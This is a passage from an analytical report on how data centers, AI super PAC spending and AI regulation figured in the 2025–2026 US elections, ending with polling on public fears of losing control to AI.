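| UMass, August (adults) | 76% | 67% | 52% | 24 points |
| CBS News exit poll, November (voters) | 87% | 78% | 62% | 25 points |

These polls used different samples and questions. About a quarter of people in the UMass poll said they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, which probably lowered the share who opposed one. But a POLITICO poll also found that opinion grew more negative and more partisan in the first half of 2026 (Long and Blaeser, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, July 2026).

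### Georgia and Virginia in 2025

Candidates first campaigned on data centers in a major election in November 2025. In Georgia, two Democrats ran for seats on the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates. They attacked rising bills and favorable deals for technology companies, and won about 60 percent of the vote against two Republican incumbents. No Democrat had won a statewide race for a state office in Georgia in almost two decades.

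The result fits Besley and Coate's argument about elected regulators, since voters could choose these candidates mainly on electricity. However, Georgians had another reason to be angry about their bills, which had risen partly to pay for two nuclear reactors that went far over budget. Turnout was also low, and city elections drew many Democrats to the polls in Atlanta.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Abigail Spanberger, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised to make them pay their own way and won by about 15 points. John McAuliff, also a Democrat, campaigned almost entirely on data centers and took a seat in the state's House of Delegates from a Republican. His race looks like better evidence than Spanberger's that the issue wins votes. But Democrats gained 13 seats in that chamber, and McAuliff might have won his with an ordinary campaign about prices and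 President Trump.

In New Jersey, the Democrat Mikie Sherrill won the governorship after promising to freeze electricity rates. The day after the 2025 elections, Goldman (2025) suggested in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* that data centers could be a sleeper issue in 2026, and many politicians evidently thought so too.

### Local votes in 2026

Some of the clearest cases of voters punishing officials over data centers were in local elections. In April 2026, voters in Festus, a small city south of St. Louis, Missouri, voted out council members who had supported a large data center. *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* describes residents in Missouri, North Carolina and Virginia voting out officials who backed such projects or offered them tax incentives. A council election resembles a single-issue vote when the council has just approved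 a huge project and done little else that people remember.

Ballot measures let people vote on data centers without choosing a candidate. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put the four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings, by about 80 percent to 20.

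Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3. The side that wanted limits won 40 of the 41, according to a count by the elections website Ballotpedia that the UMass researchers cite. Reason reported the day after the vote that the industry's side had won two. Lundry, who built a website to track these votes, counted 47 measures and 46 wins for the restrictive side. His total may be higher because of differences in counting, such as his inclusion of each of Wilmington's four rezonings.

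About 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, and 73 percent of them chose the restrictive side. His averages differ by type of measure:

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted data centers (advisory) | 10 | 81% |
| Whether to allow a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Whether to ban data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Whether to pause construction | 7 | 74% |
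| Whether to ban data centers above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Whether to adopt a planning rule that did not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required developers of very large data centers to post a bond before they could get a tax break. It passed with 87 percent of the vote. The industry's one win in Lundry's count was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

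Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture and care less about procedures. That may be right, but the averages also compare different towns, and a town voting on a specific project probably has more angry residents than one voting on a general planning rule.

The same caution applies to the results as a whole. Measures reached the ballot mostly in places where a project or a rumor of one had already caused controversy, and the 260,000 people involved are well under 1 percent of the voters in a midterm election. People who could vote against a data center usually did, but the results can't show whether they also chose a different candidate for Congress.

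### Candidates against data centers

By August both parties were running television advertisements about data centers in the races for governor of Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Florida, according to another report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In one of Pennsylvania's most competitive House districts, the Democrat Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement comparing the technology companies to earlier businesses that took what they wanted and left a mess behind (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*).

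The best-known example was Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" because Husted had promoted them and supported their tax breaks as lieutenant governor. In an August memo, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers an anchor around Husted's neck. Brown won by about five points.

Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. All three states have many data centers, and all three winners' platforms included tough positions on them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals.

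Opposing candidates often moved closer together on data centers during the campaign. Abbott endorsed an audit of data center development. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium. In Pennsylvania, the Republican challenger attacked Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, for being too friendly to technology companies. Brookings reports that Shapiro then issued an order restricting data centers.

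When rivals converge like this, the industry can lose the argument without either candidate gaining votes from it. That might explain why, according to Reason, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason suggests that Democrats could not stand out because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Alternatively, Democrats may have raised the subject mainly in difficult races, where they would have done worse whatever they talked about, or the advertisements may have been weak. Shortly before the election, campaign staff in both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

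### The CBS exit poll

The CBS News exit poll found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. Seventy-six percent opposed having a data center in their community, with large majorities opposed in every Senate battleground state and in cities, suburbs and rural areas. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were also opposed and still voted Republican.

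The poll doesn't establish CBS News's conclusion that the opposition "benefited Democratic candidates," because opponents would have leaned Democratic even if data centers had not changed any votes. Suppose Democrats and Republicans each made up 35 percent of voters and independents 30 percent. CBS's figures for each group then give total opposition of about 76 percent, which matches the poll. If every Democrat and every Republican voted for their own party, as they always had, and independents split evenly, about 56 percent of the people who opposed a local data center would have voted Democratic.

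The Republican figures are more informative. Sixty-two percent of Republicans opposed data centers. If that opposition had outweighed party loyalty for many people, a noticeable number of Republicans should have defected. That did not happen, although a small number of defectors could still have mattered in a close state.

A poll for the advocacy group Climate Power was more favorable to the Democrats. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Hart Research found the party 21 points ahead on data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power has an interest in persuading Democrats to keep campaigning on the issue. Voters also preferred the Democrats on many other issues in 2026.

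### How many votes the issue moved

By November 6 the Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their largest congressional victory in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026). They could have lost 41 of those House seats and still had a majority, so data centers would have had to swing dozens of races to determine who controlled the House. The Democrats also had many other advantages. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party, but still thinks that few people had predicted such a large victory.

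Aronoff points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign that data centers made a difference. But Democrats also won unexpectedly in places where nobody was arguing about data centers. To separate the effect of data centers from the national swing, a researcher has to estimate how the same places would have voted without a data center.

Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, did this for wind turbines in Ontario, Canada, using a natural experiment, in which something outside the researcher's control divides people or places into groups almost as a lottery would. Ontario's Liberal government had begun to pay companies a guaranteed price for wind power, and in 2009 it took away local councils' right to refuse turbines. Companies then built wherever the wind was strong and a landowner would sign a contract. Local people had little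 say, so turbines did not simply go to places that already liked or disliked the Liberals.

Stokes compared 6,186 voting precincts, with an average of 350 voters each, across the provincial elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011. By 2011, 184 of them had an active proposal or a working turbine, and 52 had a working one. The main model was:

Liberal vote share = the precinct's usual level + the change in all precincts that year + the effect of a turbine + an unexplained remainder

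The first term accounts for some precincts always voting more Liberal than others. The second removes the general swing, the most important thing to remove in a study of 2026. The remainder is the additional loss in precincts with turbines. The method assumes that votes in precincts with and without turbines would otherwise have shifted in parallel, as they had fairly closely before most of the turbines arrived.

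The Liberals lost an additional 4 to 5 points where a company had proposed a turbine and 8 to 10 points where one was already running. Stokes checked this by using wind strength to predict which precincts would get proposals, then comparing 354 pairs of otherwise similar precincts. The estimated loss was about 8 points within 3 kilometers of a proposed turbine. There was no significant difference in 2003, before the policy existed, as we would expect if turbines caused the loss.

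Voters also seem to have blamed the right level of government. In federal elections, where the Liberals had no responsibility for the policy, the party's loss near turbines was only about a quarter as large. The effect extended about 3 kilometers from the turbines and disappeared by 4 or 5.

But few people live that close to a turbine. Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost about 6,050 votes across the province. That was probably too few to change the result in any district, but newspapers blamed turbines when the party fell one seat short of a majority. The government then stopped approving new wind projects, even though 90 percent of Ontarians had told a pollster in 2010 that they supported wind energy in their region. Like the American senators in the study by Bouton and colleagues, it responded to a small, committed group.

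Nobody has yet published a study of this quality on data centers. The closest is a memo by Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, which compared 1,540 counties in 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports that counties with large data centers moved 2.2 points further toward the Democrats than other counties in the same states. The pattern held in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of the 27 races for governor or senator. After adjustments for past voting, population, race and other differences, among counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024, those with a proposed data center moved 1.1 points further toward the Democrats.

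The memo warns that this is only an association. Unlike Ontario's wind turbines, which local councils could not refuse, American data centers often need local approval, and developers choose where to build them. Developers look for power lines, fiber-optic cables and cheap land near growing cities, and such places may have been moving toward the Democrats for other reasons. The drop from about 2 points to 1 after the adjustments does not measure that bias directly, because the two figures cover different groups of counties.

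A county is also far larger than a precinct. If only a tenth of a county's voters lived near its data center, those voters would have to move by 22 points to shift the county by 2.2 points. More plausibly, local news and worries about bills reached people across the county, or the counties differed in some way the group did not measure.

In strongly Republican counties with data centers, the number of Republican votes fell by an additional 1.1 percent, while the number of Democratic votes did not change significantly. Some Republicans may therefore have stayed home instead of switching parties. This differs from Ontario, where most of the shift came from people who changed parties. A voter who stays home changes the margin by one vote, half as much as a voter who switches.

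The comparison could also miss part of the effect. Everyone in Ohio could see Brown's advertisements, including people in counties without a data center. If the advertisements changed votes equally across the state, a comparison of counties within Ohio would not show that effect.

Better evidence would start with precinct results from before and after companies announced their projects. Researchers could compare places that got a data center with places that a developer seriously considered but rejected for technical reasons. They could also check whether governors and utility commissioners, who can do something about data centers, lost more support than members of Congress, who mostly can't. To measure the effect of advertising, a campaign could show its data center advertisement in randomly chosen areas. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign would help show who changed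 their minds.

On current evidence, Republicans probably lost some votes over data centers in areas near existing and planned sites. The issue may have decided a few close local races, but it is unlikely to have given Democrats control of Congress.

### A stand-in for AI, or a building nobody wants nearby

Even if data centers did move votes, those votes may have had little to do with AI, though several commentators think there was a connection. In its article on the fight over AI power, Brookings calls data centers the most visible part of AI and therefore a proxy for people's feelings about the technology. Residents can't vote on whether a company trains a more powerful model, but they can oppose the building where the company would train it at a zoning hearing. Brookings also sees the dispute as a fight over whether democratic institutions or a few executives will control AI.

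Some survey answers support this. In the UMass poll, people who opposed a local data center gave general distrust of AI and the industry as one reason, along with environmental damage, land use and bills (UMass Poll, *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction*, 2026). In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. Millman reports that distrust of large technology companies crosses party lines (*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026).

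But distrust of companies and politicians is common in disputes about landfills and highways too. The Salata Institute, a climate research center at Harvard, describes a YouGov survey in which support for a nearby data center depended most on whether people thought it would make their community a better or worse place to live. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, said that people judge data centers as they judge other large industrial projects. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), which analyzes Reddit discussions, similarly concludes from earlier research that people accept data centers on certain conditions instead of simply rejecting them.

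Voters are also more likely to oppose data centers close to home. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, reported by Lundry, respondents split 40 to 40 on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. If people opposed data centers mainly because they objected to AI, they should oppose distant ones nearly as much as local ones.

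Trump's strongest supporters also favor AI development more than they favor data centers near their homes. In a CNBC poll, nearly 55 percent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27 percent wanted a pause. But only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40 percent would oppose one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Voters in Ontario similarly punished the government over wind turbines, even though the province overwhelmingly liked wind power.

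The evidence suggests that this was mostly a dispute about bills and neighborhoods, though unease about AI also motivated a minority. The 15 percent in TrueDot's survey who named harm from AI as their worry give a rough idea of that minority's size, but others may have felt the same unease and chosen electricity bills because bills were easier to explain. Democrats may also be more inclined than Republicans to connect data centers with their concerns about AI. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year, and that Democrats accounted for much of the rise.

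A survey experiment could test the two views. Researchers could describe a building with the same noise, water use and power demand to all respondents, but tell half that it would train AI systems and the other half that it would store bank records. They could also tell some respondents that the owner had guaranteed to pay for all the building's electricity. If the guarantee removed most of the opposition and the word "AI" made little difference, a politician could satisfy these voters by making companies pay for their own electricity and build somewhere else, without slowing the development of AI.

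## Candidates and campaign money for and against AI regulation

Few candidates in 2026 campaigned mainly on rules for AI systems, such as safety testing, rather than on data centers. The best-known exception was Alex Bores, a state legislator from Manhattan. Groups with ties to rival AI companies spent more than $20 million for or against him, and in June he lost a Democratic primary for Congress to an opponent who had supported the same AI safety law. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought about regulating AI, and the November general election was not much more informative.

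### Two networks of super PACs

Most of the AI money came from two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Its main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and the firm's founders. Together they gave $125 million, according to Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026).

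Public First began a few months later as a direct rival. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes blocking state laws unless Congress passes its own adequate rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. If that condition covered every Anthropic gift, the $24.3 million that the nonprofit passed to its super PACs must have come from other donors, whom it does not have to name.

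Each network has one super PAC for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans. Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Such a group raises a large fund, rewards friendly politicians in both parties and attacks a few opponents. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said the spending was partly a signal to other politicians (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). If a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of attack advertisements, the industry gets what it wanted, whatever voters think about AI.

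There is some evidence of this fear. Futurism (2026) describes a Financial Times report that strategists had advised Democratic candidates not to antagonize pro-AI groups, even though AI regulation was popular.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

The district covers central Manhattan and is safely Democratic, so the primary winner was very likely to go to Congress. Jerrold Nadler, who had served there since the 1990s, was retiring. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026) reports that he endorsed Micah Lasher, another state legislator, in February. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and the lawyer George Conway were also running.

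Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. He centered his campaign, including his advertisements, on AI regulation. He promised to tax companies' use of AI, protect children and require large developers to be more open about safety testing, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026).

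Leading the Future began spending against him in December 2025. In one early advertisement, the group argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," according to KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Public First began spending to support him in February.

Sledge reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at over $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Rogelberg's total is $27 million, and KERA News puts the total above $29 million when it includes other AI and technology groups. One of those groups, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one or more on every count that separates the two sides, so his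 defeat can't be attributed to overwhelming AI industry money against him.

In a televised debate, Bores's rivals Schlossberg and Lasher also attacked him over the technology executives funding the super PACs that supported him, according to City & State (2026). Schlossberg called him "in the pocket of big tech," and Lasher said that no big AI company was backing his own campaign. Both evidently thought that ties to an AI company would lose a candidate votes, even if the company wanted more regulation.

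Bores was also open to criticism for having worked at the data company Palantir. He said he quit over its work on immigration enforcement (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026).

Lasher led in two polls in the last weeks of the campaign. In mid-May, Emerson College Polling (2026) found that 22 percent of 425 likely voters supported Lasher, 20 percent supported Bores and 32 percent were undecided. Bores led by 8 points among men and Lasher by 9 among women. About two weeks later, Lasher led by 32 to 21 percent in a poll of 416 Democrats aged 50 or older for AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans.

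In the AARP poll, 49 percent of older voters said threats to democracy mattered most in deciding how to vote, 9 percent said prices, and 8 percent said jobs and the economy. AI was not on the list, so we can't tell how many would have chosen it. Democrats in Manhattan were unlikely to disagree much about threats to democracy, so voters who put that issue first would probably have chosen between them on other grounds, such as experience or endorsements.

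On June 23 Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supported a pause in data center construction, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out.

### How each side read the result

Bores said the AI industry's richest investors had tried to make an example of him and had instead learned how ready people were to push back. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Leading the Future did not celebrate his defeat, and its co-founder Josh Vlasto said the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national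 framework with "strong and smart guardrails."

Before the vote, Public First's chair, Brad Carson, told NOTUS that even a very narrow loss would prove there was political support for regulating AI. He also advised against reading too much into the result, since other issues might affect it. That was better advice, because the result was a weak test of political support if a win and a narrow loss would both have proved it.

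Kovacevich thought neither network got what it wanted. Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of it. He also doubted that AI was a top priority for voters. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

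NOTUS called the race one of the purest tests of voters' feelings about AI in 2026, and one candidate did talk about AI constantly. But his main opponent had backed the same law. Because the two differed little on AI, the issue could change few votes, however much weight voters gave it.

Bores's rise from single digits to second place may mean that many voters wanted a candidate who would stand up to the AI companies. But the attacks on him also made him nationally known and brought him $15 million or more in outside support, and a candidate with that much help might have risen as far on another issue. Lasher had endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor, and $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

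By contrast, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won a smaller race for the state Senate on the same day. He had refused a White House request to drop a bill on AI transparency, despite pressure to do so, and campaigned against AI super PACs and wealthy technology donors. His victory suggests that defying a Republican president on AI did not ruin his candidacy, though it doesn't show that his defiance won him any votes.

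### The general election

After the primaries, the AI networks largely stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress. Using federal spending records and independent race ratings, Sledge showed that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races as of late October. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42 percent of it on Bores's race. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and had $34 million left across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings. Stan reports that Leading the Future ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

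Sledge and the observers he interviewed concluded that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. That would explain why Leading the Future left so much money unspent. But a group that only wants allies in Congress would also have reason to prefer primaries. Most districts reliably elect one party, so the primary in effect decides who wins the seat. Fewer people vote in primaries, so the same advertising budget can sway a larger share of them.

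Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money behind Graham lower, at nearly $4.1 million, including the groups' spending on her primary runoff.

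Supporters of regulation had their clearest success in Colorado's 8th district. Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. Larsen's group, You Can Push Back, had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel win the primary.

The table lists these and other races in which AI groups spent money, with figures from White. The last column gives the November result, even where the group spent on the primary.

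| Race | AI group and amount | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, nearly $4.1 million | For Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | You Can Push Back, $977,000 (primary) | For Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 (primary) | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
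| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Against Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 (primary) | For Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | For Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 (primary) | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

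The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. White calls the Alliance for a Better Future a conservative AI group.

Some widely quoted totals combine this money with much larger sums from the crypto industry. Of the $250 million in White's headline, about $170 million came from crypto groups and $79 million from AI groups. White also found that the two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of the money on the losing side was spent in Ohio, where crypto groups put more than $64 million into trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Brown campaigned against data centers, but the groups opposed him over crypto, so their loss should not count as a defeat for AI super PACs.

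### Why wins and losses are weak evidence

The national swing against Republicans explains many of the results in the table. Republicans mostly lost, whether the network that supported them wanted more AI regulation or less, so any group that backed them would have looked unpopular. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which Republicans backed by either side also mostly lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Marques, whom Public First had helped in the primary, lost in a district that had been redrawn in his party's favor.

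A high win rate would have been no better as evidence. Fairshake, the crypto network, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Groups that give modest sums to likely winners gain both goodwill and an impressive record. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI groups usually support incumbents, who usually win.

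Many voters who saw the AI groups' advertisements would not have known that the advertisements were connected to AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. One Leading the Future super PAC praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for fighting back against MAGA, Trump's political movement. Another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs likewise ran advertisements that favored or criticized Trump depending on the audience. If such an advertisement changed someone's vote, it was because of that person's opinion of Trump.

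The groups may still get what they want from the winners. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the industry's spending in both parties would certainly affect how members of Congress vote. That could happen even if no voters thought about AI.

### Experiments on candidates' AI positions

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by assigning positions to candidates at random. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), published in January for the Institute for Family Studies, comes closest to a direct test. Its survey of almost 6,200 Americans combined a national sample with larger samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan.

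Each person read that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district supported one of three AI policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that would supply data centers. People then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone subtracted the share who said "less likely" from the share who said "more likely."

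Support for liability helped candidates of both parties among both Trump and Kamala Harris voters in 2024. Harris voters disliked the other two positions. Trump voters nationally were close to neutral on both, but wanting to limit state laws hurt Republicans with Trump voters in the 17 states where he did best and helped them in the states where he did worst. Toscano and Stone mainly report the direction of these effects. Their measure doesn't show how many votes would change, because a voter who is "less likely" to support a Republican may still be almost certain to do so.

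The design has other weaknesses. People did not have to weigh AI against other issues, because they never chose between two candidates who also differed on health care or taxes. Only the liability position mentioned children, so some of its popularity may reflect concern for children rather than a wish to regulate AI. Dividing the sample by position, candidate's party, voter's party and type of state produces 36 groups averaging about 170 people, small enough that chance could produce some large differences between them. The institute had also campaigned against limits on state AI laws. Toscano and Stone themselves warn readers to be skeptical of what people say about changing their votes.

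In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries that asked people about AI regulations rather than candidates. The choices included whether to put innovation or safety first and whether governments or companies should oversee AI. This kind of study can show which rules people prefer, but not whether they would give up a candidate they like to get those rules.

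No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made people choose between two candidates with different AI positions, so there is no good estimate of how many votes such a difference would change. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. For example, 2,000 people could each see five pairs of invented candidates, with randomly assigned parties and positions on prices, health care and AI, and choose one candidate from each pair. If the candidates differed on AI in half of the pairs, the study would produce 5,000 useful choices and have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person would choose several times. It could detect an effect about as large as the 8 points that Leeper and Robison found for taxing the rich, but could easily miss an effect of 1 point, which would still be enough to decide a close race.

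### AI on campaign websites

Real candidates' positions on AI were often less distinct than positions in an experiment would be. The Washington Post looked at campaign websites in the summer of 2026 and found candidates in at least 45 states who mentioned AI, as Desjardins and Anderson reported on PBS in August. The subject had spread widely, but a state counted if even one candidate mentioned AI, so the figure doesn't show what share of candidates had an AI policy.

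Data centers accounted for by far the largest share of the AI policies on these sites. Clara Ence Morse, one of the Post's reporters, said that neither party had yet settled on a position on AI. Democrats mentioned AI more often and more critically, while Republicans tended to stress national security and competition with China. But a candidate's general politics predicted their position on AI less reliably than their position on abortion or immigration. A voter who wanted stricter rules for advanced AI systems therefore could not rely on party labels to find a candidate who agreed, and a candidate's website might offer only a plan for data centers.

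## What the public thinks about losing control to AI

In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These fears seem to have had little to do with which issues people put first. Pollsters have mostly asked about extinction, which is easy to imagine as a sudden disaster, and have hardly ever asked about a gradual loss of control.

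Losing control to AI is a different worry from more familiar ones such as losing a job. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. That could happen even if the company that owned the trucks had perfect control over them. A government could also protect workers, hold down electricity bills and keep chatbots away from children while AI systems took over decisions that nobody could later take back.

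### How it compares with other worries

More people worry about technology's nearer harms than about human extinction. In a YouGov survey, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 79 percent about children's development. The survey asked about technology in general, so some of the 41 percent may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

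The gap probably widens when people have to pick one concern about AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 percent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 percent about blackouts and 21 percent about job losses, leaving about a quarter for everything else.

Support for human control is much higher when people can call several things important. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Only about half called promoting innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

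In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of those asked worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A politician could address the first worry by punishing misuse, without limiting what companies let AI systems decide.

### Extinction, rogue agents and gradual change

Estimates of how many people fear a catastrophe also depend on how the question is worded. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports how many voters thought extinction was likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a POLITICO poll by Public First (the London polling company, not the super PAC network). Blue Rose Research (2026) asked about AI that became more intelligent than humans.

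| Source and dates in 2026 | Sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Express Tribune, September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Blue Rose Research, January 22–25 | 8,559 people | AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful | 69% |
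| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

These results can all be right. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could truthfully say that extinction is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that they are very concerned about it. The POLITICO figure includes 17 percent who called the risk "almost certain." Some of them may have meant that a risk almost certainly exists, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

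None of the four questions describes how the disaster would happen. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is more specific and reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That suggests a machine going rogue, much like the surprise attack that Christiano considered the stereotype. AP-NORC's question about human control could cover a sudden or gradual loss of control, and people could agree with it without thinking of any particular danger.

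The closest evidence on gradual loss of control comes from questions about what people would let AI decide. In a July YouGov poll, 73 percent did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11 percent did. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves. Yet the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 percent in November 2024 to 72 percent.

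Using a chatbot is not the same as giving up control, and most people probably see no conflict between the two answers. But in the September poll that Labow describes, 10 percent of adults had used AI or planned to use it to decide something as personal as whom to vote for. People who tell pollsters that humans should stay in charge could gradually lose control through many such choices, each of them convenient.

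No major pollster in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured this worry directly by asking how likely it is that, over the next thirty years, governments and companies will hand so many decisions to AI that people can't take them back.

### Fear without priority

The Argument's poll suggests that most voters who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity don't rank it highly as an issue. Only 6 percent of the voters polled named AI as one of their top two issues, while 25 percent thought extinction likely but didn't name AI.

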